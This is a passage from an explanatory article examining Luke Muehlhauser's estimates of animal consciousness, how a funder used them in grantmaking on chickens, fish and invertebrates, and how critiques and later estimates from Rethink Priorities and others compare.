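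That average comes almost entirely from the top of the range. The midpoint of the curve is only about 0.02. Using it instead of the average, with the other inputs unchanged, would make the campaigns about 75 times as effective as the fund, not 10,000 times. At the bottom of Muehlhauser's range, they would be less effective than the fund. A lognormal curve through the same two end points would give a chicken about 1,500 times the weight of a human. Grilo's headline figure therefore depends more on how he averaged a very wide guess than on facts about chickens, and it comes from the kind of multiplication that Muehlhauser had warned against.

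*Moral Weights of Animals, Considering Viewpoint Uncertainty* (2022), by Richard Bruns and Jim Davies, neither used nor cited Muehlhauser's figures. Bruns and Davies ran a simulation 10,000 times, each time picking one theory of how much animals suffer and one theory of how much that suffering matters. They set each theory's chance of being picked by guessing what share of scholars hold it. For example, they gave 3% to the view that animals are unconscious, 62% to the view that animals suffer less than humans from the same event, and 30% to the view that they suffer equally. They called for a survey of experts to replace these guesses.

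Their median weights, which already account for the chance that the animals feel nothing, were 0.002 for chickens and 0.0005 for salmon. By those medians, helping 10,000 salmon would still be 2.5 times as good as helping 1,000 chickens. This gives Muehlhauser's comparison of fish and chickens some independent support, though the weights are guesses. For every animal except the elephant, their 90% interval ran from roughly zero to the full weight of a human.

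### The funder's later position

In November 2023 Emily Oehlsen responded to an essay arguing that the funder should give far more to animals. She wrote that the funder's moral weights were "based in part on Luke Muehlhauser's past work" and were lower than those of Rethink Priorities, a research group whose work on the subject the funder had helped pay for. According to the essay, the best animal grants were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best human ones. The funder estimated that the gap was at most tenfold, which she considered well within the margin of error.

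The weights did not determine how much money went to animals. The funder had separate standards for animal and human grants and had not focused on comparing the two directly. In the same discussion, a reader quoted a 2022 comment in which Muehlhauser called his numbers "extremely made up" and said it would not be hard to produce more reasonable moral weights. He had spent more time on the probabilities but thought they would probably be different by 2022 too.

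In 2024 the funder was still comparing species using single-number moral weights that Muehlhauser had estimated internally. It has not released them, so outsiders can't check how it turned a range as wide as 0.00005 to 10 into one number. It sometimes tested a grant against Rethink Priorities' figures as well, but this seldom changed a decision, because most of the money already went to chickens and fish.

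Invertebrates lost much of their support that year for other reasons. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, announced that it would stop funding several small areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. These included farmed invertebrates and wild animals, according to a reply about Rethink Priorities in the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding*. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* also listed farmed shrimp. Good Ventures wrote that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work", so the decision is not evidence that the funder now thought insects or shrimp less likely to be conscious. The Navigation Fund committed to supporting Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026.

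Fish remained a priority for Open Philanthropy, whose *Fish welfare* page lists 2024 grants of $363,054 to the University of Stirling for research on electrical stunning and $831,750 to Wageningen University for work on wild-caught fish. Those two grants alone come to about $1.2 million, comparable to the total Bollard had recommended for fish by June 2017.

In February 2026 the funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technology to reduce the suffering of fish during capture and slaughter. It expected to spend about $7 million, and more if the proposals were exceptional (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Its *Request for Proposals* gives the scale of the problem as a reason: fish farms slaughter over 100 billion fish a year, and only about 0.5% of them, the salmon, are reliably stunned unconscious first. The funder asked for methods that would work on a large scale, make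 fish insensible instantly and keep them insensible until death. It invited full proposals in October and planned to announce its final decisions by 31 December 2026.

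## Do the numbers stand up to criticism and to later estimates?

Nobody can know for certain whether a chicken is conscious, so Muehlhauser's 70% estimate can't be checked directly. Critics have questioned what such a number means and whether his method can justify it. Other researchers have since produced their own estimates, which offer a partial check.

### Is there a fact for the probabilities to be about?

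In the 2017 question session, a forum user asked whether "Is an insect conscious?" has an objectively correct answer. If someone eats off a flat rock, whether the rock is a table depends on how people choose to use the word "table". If "conscious" works the same way, someone who knew everything about a fly's nervous system could still choose whether to call the fly conscious. The user worried that giving a probability of "10%" made it sound as if there were a fact to discover.

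Muehlhauser agreed that consciousness was not objective in that sense, and said the final question for him was what he should care about. He kept the ordinary phrasing because qualifying every sentence would be cumbersome, and he thought it no worse than asking how likely it is that a city has a mountain. The user accepted this as a practical choice but thought it was riskier when talking about consciousness. People who believe there is a hidden fact about whether insects are conscious may speculate about an insect's inner life or defer to consciousness experts. The user thought they should instead decide which mental processes matter and then check whether insects have them.

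Brian Tomasik, then at the Foundational Research Institute, took the idea further in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016*. He agreed with Muehlhauser that consciousness has no sharp boundary, but he concluded that everything fits the concept to some degree. A human might fit it 99% and an electron 0.01%, where the percentages are degrees of resemblance rather than probabilities. Muehlhauser replied that some things fall entirely outside a vague concept. An electron isn't slightly furniture, and someone who loves brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to be slightly fond of sea slugs. Tomasik granted this for ordinary conversation, but he thought tiny degrees could still matter to someone trying to maximize a total, because the universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons.

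The mountain comparison shows that a probability can be meaningful even when the word is vague, but it helps more with some animals than others. A person may be unsure whether a city has a mountain because they haven't seen a map, or because they don't know whether a 300-meter hill on the map counts. More information about the city would remove only the first doubt. Muehlhauser's doubt about chimpanzees seems to be mostly of the first kind, since he doesn't know whether they have the capacities that human consciousness might require. With fruit flies, he is also quite unsure what he would count as consciousness. Two people could therefore give flies 10% and 40% while agreeing on all the facts about flies.

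Muehlhauser considered a related objection to functionalism serious and had no preferred answer to it. Under a sufficiently contrived interpretation, almost any physical system can count as carrying out almost any computation, so functionalism would make consciousness trivially common.

### One person's values

The second column of the table depends on Muehlhauser's own values. The forum user who objected to basing grants on them also asked why the funder didn't investigate moral status directly. Muehlhauser replied that he was doing so, as someone who doesn't believe in objective values. He thinks the thing left to discover is what particular creatures would value if they knew more and had longer to think. Philosophers call this kind of view ideal advisor theory.

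The user pointed out that denying objective values is no more widely accepted than believing in them, and that many philosophers who deny them don't reduce ethics to idealized preferences. The user also suspected that several staff members had picked up such a niche view from one another rather than reached it independently. The user thought a survey of what different moral theories imply, or a purely empirical report, would have been more useful.

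Muehlhauser answered that a funder can't wait for moral philosophy to be finished, so it has to act on some assumptions and should at least examine them. His colleagues who worked most on these questions gave ideal advisor theory unusual weight, and he thought they would learn less from a neutral survey of theories they had already discounted. He admitted that even a year spent writing up the best case for the theory would probably not convince the user, or fully convince Muehlhauser himself.

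He also said that readers with other views could use the empirical parts of the report and draw their own conclusions. This answers the objection for most of the first column, because someone who believes in objective values can still ask whether a cow has what the human examples have in common, but it doesn't answer it for the second. The objection therefore matters little for cows and chickens, whose two figures are close together, but a lot for flies and crabs. Muehlhauser had no rebuttal to the suspicion that his colleagues' agreement was not independent.

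It is hard to see how anyone could settle such a dispute. According to Open Philanthropy's notes on their 2016 conversation, Muehlhauser and Tomasik considered a partial test in which each would learn many more true facts and they would see which way their moral intuitions moved. They expected even this to provide only a little evidence.

### Calibration and the pull toward 50%

Muehlhauser admitted that he couldn't show his judgments were well calibrated. Practice can't fix this, because people become calibrated by learning the answers to earlier questions, and those answers aren't available for animal consciousness. Even his bet on a future poll of scientists would only test how well he predicts their opinions.

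He also accepted that his uncertainty pulls many of his figures toward an ignorance prior, the probability someone assigns before weighing any evidence, which he put at around 50%. This helps explain why his chimpanzee figure is so low and his crab figure so high, which he expected to surprise lay readers. His distrust of published research adds to the pull. When he read the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's book arguing for global workspace theory, he guessed that many of the studies in it would not survive replication or close scrutiny.

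The 50% starting point depends on dividing the possibilities into two, conscious and not conscious. Someone equally ignorant might divide them into three: no experience, experience of some alien kind, and experience like a human's. Equal shares would then give human-like experience 33%. Evidence about animals doesn't settle which division is right, so someone as uncertain as Muehlhauser could reach noticeably different numbers.

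Muehlhauser's argument that people's choices already imply probabilities supports stating some number, but not any particular one. Treating fish differently from rocks implies only a probability above zero, and taking his 100-to-1 bet implies only a probability above about 1%, so neither choice is a reason to say 60% rather than 70%.

His other defense, that numbers make it easier to disagree, has held up better. In 2019 Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues at Rethink Priorities published a collection of personal views, *Opinion: Estimating Invertebrate Sentience*. One of the four contributors, Peter Hurford, cited Muehlhauser's table as a model for stating his own probabilities and added chimpanzees to his list so that readers could compare his estimates with Muehlhauser's.

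### Are the figures for mammals and birds too low?

Muehlhauser predicted that most experts on animal consciousness would find his figures too low for mammals, and probably for every animal in the table except the fly and the crab. He thought they would disagree partly because he was more uncertain than they were. He also suspected a selection effect, since people who doubt that many animals are conscious are unlikely to build a career on the subject.

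Several public statements fit the prediction. In the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness (2012), a group of scientists stated that all mammals and birds have the neurological basis for consciousness. Daniela Waldhorn cited the declaration when she rated cows and chickens "very probably" conscious in the Rethink Priorities collection. Her colleague Jason Schukraft wrote in the forum discussion of Waldhorn and colleagues that he was very confident that dogs, pigs, cows, rats and apes are sentient. But Marcus Davis gave chickens a range of 50% to 90%, whose midpoint is Muehlhauser's 70%. These statements are not a survey of animal researchers, and people who volunteer a view may differ from their colleagues. The statements therefore can't show what most experts think or whether a selection effect explains their views.

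Muehlhauser's account of the field's history complicates the appeal to selection. For most of the 20th century, researchers on animal behavior hesitated to credit animals with sophisticated minds. They followed Morgan's Canon, an 1894 rule against explaining behavior by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Muehlhauser used this history to argue that the field had, if anything, underrated animals. Both claims can be true, because a scientist can spend a career on how pigeons navigate without believing that pigeons feel anything, while specialists in animal consciousness are a smaller and more self-selected group, on which Muehlhauser had no data.

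Unreliable studies are a good reason for doubt when the evidence that an animal is conscious comes mainly from a few striking experiments. They are a weaker reason for doubt about mammals such as cows. The case for cows rests largely on their shared ancestry with humans and their similar brains, and failed replications of behavioral studies would not affect that evidence. Muehlhauser thought it more reasonable than not to start by assuming that mammals are conscious. Anyone who gives the similarity of mammalian brains more weight than he did has good reason to put cows above 75%. The argument for a higher estimate is weaker for chickens, since some established theories of consciousness would exclude them.

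### Are numbers for invertebrates premature?

After about a year of reviewing evidence on invertebrates, Rethink Priorities' team of four split evenly over whether to publish probabilities. Waldhorn and colleagues compromised by each writing a personal opinion.

Schukraft argued against publishing numbers. Research usually covers a narrow group, such as one genus of fly, while a practical program would affect a much larger one, such as insects. Nobody knows how well an estimate for the narrow group applies to the larger one. Readers would remember the numbers and forget the qualifications, since "caveats don't fit into spreadsheets." The figures might also put off biologists whose help the organization needed, because scientific journals seldom print probabilities based on intuition.

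Waldhorn also thought the field was too immature for numbers to be informative. She instead sorted animals into ordered verbal categories with written criteria. She rated octopuses "very probably" conscious, honey bees, crabs, crayfish and fruit flies "probably" conscious, and ants, spiders and cockroaches "possibly" conscious. She rated earthworms "probably" not conscious.

Davis and Hurford published numbers anyway. Davis wanted readers to see how the research had affected his beliefs. He thought the ranking of animals was more informative than any single figure, and called it "probably foolhardy" to put his point estimates directly into a cost-effectiveness calculation. Hurford thought that the team owed readers the clearest possible conclusions, and that numbers would make disagreements more precise.

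Schukraft was right to worry about misuse, because Charity Entrepreneurship had already relabeled Muehlhauser's probability of consciousness as the "odds of feeling pain". The point about narrow groups also applies to Muehlhauser, who used one species of fruit fly to represent insects. Waldhorn put fruit flies in a higher category than ants, so Muehlhauser's figure for fruit flies does not represent insects in general.

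But others later supplied numbers anyway. When Rethink Priorities built a statistical model, Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, converted Waldhorn's verbal categories into numerical ranges and used them as inputs. A reader of the 2019 piece had suggested a better safeguard, asking each author to say how far another 1,000 hours of research might move their estimate. A single figure of 45% doesn't show whether a person expects to end up between 42% and 47% after that research or has almost no idea where they would end up.

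### Later estimates

| | What it measures | How they produced it | Cows | Chickens | Fruit flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, first column (2017) | Consciousness as in the human examples | One person's intuition after a broad survey | 75% | 70% | 10% |
| Muehlhauser, second column (2017) | Consciousness he would morally care about | The same, plus a forecast of his values | 80% | 80% | 25% |
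| Waldhorn and colleagues (2019) | Sentience or consciousness | Separate personal judgments after a year's review | 60–95% (Davis); "very probably yes" (Waldhorn) | 50–90% (Davis); "very probably yes" (Waldhorn) | 5–50% (Davis); 30% (Hurford); "probably yes" (Waldhorn) |
| Duffy | Sentience (mean) | The 2019 judgments, adjusted by a count of traits | 91% | 88% | 45% |
| Digital Consciousness Model (2026) | Consciousness (median) | Expert ratings of traits, run through 13 perspectives | not modeled | 47–49% | not modeled |

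Duffy's figures depend partly on the 2019 opinions, because her model starts from an equal mixture of the judgments by Davis, Waldhorn and Hurford. The model then raises an animal's probability if the animal has more relevant traits than the number that can operate unconsciously in humans. Duffy deliberately reduced the size of this adjustment, by an amount she described as somewhat arbitrary. The evidence raised the mean probability from 82% to 88% for chickens, from 85% to 91% for cows and from 43% to 45% for fruit flies, so most of each final figure came from the starting opinions.

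Duffy's mean for salmon is 45%, well below Muehlhauser's 60% for trout, but this is poor evidence that he rated fish too highly. The 2019 opinions did not cover salmon, so she started from the figures for crabs, and the starting point strongly affects the result.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that chickens are conscious without using those opinions. The researchers designed the model mainly to assess AI systems and included chickens and humans for comparison. Two experts estimated how likely chickens were to have each of about 200 traits, such as consistent preferences. The model uses these ratings to update a starting probability of one in six, separately under 13 theories and looser perspectives on consciousness. The results ranged from 20% under higher-order theory to 82% under a view that emphasizes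 control of a body. The median was 47% when all the perspectives counted equally and 49% when they were weighted by 13 experts' ratings of their plausibility.

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that chickens have a 50% chance of being conscious. They chose a low starting probability because it made differences between systems easy to see. The model also includes theories whose defenders deny that most animals are conscious. Researchers developed many of the theories with humans in mind, which may bias the list of traits toward those easy to recognize in people. Even humans reached only 85%, since the model leaves out what people know from their own experience.

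The strength of the evidence is more useful than the final percentage, because the same evidence is compatible with different percentages depending on the starting probability. For chickens, the ratings multiply the odds of consciousness by about 4.6. A starting probability of one in six, or odds of 1 to 5, becomes odds of 4.6 to 5, or about 48%. One in three becomes about 70%, which is Muehlhauser's figure, and 60% becomes about 87%, close to Duffy's. The calculation is rough because the multiplier shifts somewhat with the starting point.

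Rethink Priorities is better known for its welfare ranges, which measure the difference between the best and worst welfare an animal can have. Its *Welfare Range Estimates* compares these ranges with the human one, assuming that the animal is sentient and that only pleasure and pain matter. A welfare range of 0.3 would mean that the difference between the animal's best and worst welfare is three tenths of a human's, not that the animal has a 30% chance of being conscious. Duffy also multiplied the welfare ranges by the probabilities of sentience, which gave medians of about 0.33 for chickens and 0.014 for black soldier flies. The combined figure for chickens is more than twenty times the one for flies, while their probability of sentience is about three times as high.

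### Why the fruit fly figures differ more

The single-number estimates of consciousness or sentience range from 70% to 88% for chickens and from 10% to 45% for flies. These exclude the Digital Consciousness Model, which has no fruit fly result. The top of Davis's own range is ten times the bottom for flies, but less than twice the bottom for chickens.

The main reason is that different kinds of evidence about flies conflict. Chickens are vertebrates with hundreds of millions of neurons and fairly flexible behavior, so it makes limited difference which of these a person emphasizes. All four of Muehlhauser's factors counted against flies, but Rethink Priorities found a good deal of sophisticated behavior in them. Flies scatter when a shadow passes overhead, but starved flies keep feeding when one does. Flies also endure electric shocks to reach a cue they associate with alcohol. After the review,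 Hurford gave neuron counts less weight and put flies at 30%, up from the 10% he thought he would have given beforehand. By then he found it hard to name sophisticated abilities that chickens have and honey bees lack.

Some of that increase may be due to how much scientists study flies. Rethink Priorities found positive evidence for 71% of its listed features in fruit flies, 63% in honey bees and 57% in crabs. It marked 20%, 31% and 37% of the features as "unknown", respectively. Among the features with some evidence either way, the positive share is about 90% for all three animals. Flies therefore have a higher total mostly because scientists have studied them more. Positive findings may also be easier to publish, a bias that Hurford counted against his own estimate.

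Davis considered simple learning weak evidence of consciousness because the team found it in almost everything they examined, including single-celled organisms and the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. People who disagree about how much such behavior proves will disagree most about animals for which behavior is the main evidence of consciousness.

Duffy's 45% for flies also averages differing opinions. Hurford's contribution centers on 30%. If Davis's averages about 25%, Waldhorn's "probably yes" must average a little over 70% to produce the starting mean of 43%. The final distribution has a median of only 33%, and its middle 90% runs from 7% to 92%, a range that includes Muehlhauser's first figure of 10%. Differences in definition don't explain why his figure is lower, because sentience, in the sense of feeling pleasure or pain, requires consciousness and something more, so it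 should be less likely than consciousness alone.

The agreement on chickens is weaker evidence than it seems, because the similar figures partly reflect similar starting assumptions. Davis said that his views on chickens and cows had hardly changed during the project, since he had learned little new about them.

### Formal expert elicitation

All these estimates depend on informal judgment at some stage, and even the Digital Consciousness Model used only two experts on chickens. West (2026), in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, proposes formal expert elicitation to replace the "meta-consensus" that the philosopher Jonathan Birch relies on for policy on possibly sentient beings. A meta-consensus is roughly an agreement among scientists about which views are reasonable, even though they disagree about which is right. Birch wants the public to authorize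 the important moral judgments in such policy, but West objects that relying on a meta-consensus leaves scientists making consequential moral judgments for which the public can't hold them to account.

In a typical elicitation, the organizers choose experts by a stated procedure and agree on exact definitions. The experts give their estimates separately, discuss their reasons and revise, and the organizers combine the answers using a rule they set in advance. West values this process because it makes the experts' value judgments visible and open to democratic oversight. Muehlhauser's two columns were a step in that direction because they partly separated his view of the animals from his view of what matters, but they reflected only his own values.

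Asking a panel of experts for their estimates would reduce the dependence on one person, and it could test Muehlhauser's prediction that experts would give higher figures for mammals. It would not remove the selection effect he suspected unless the panel included scientists from outside the study of animal consciousness. It also would not solve the calibration problem. Some organizers give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers, but the answers about which animals are conscious aren't known, so the test questions would have to be about something else.
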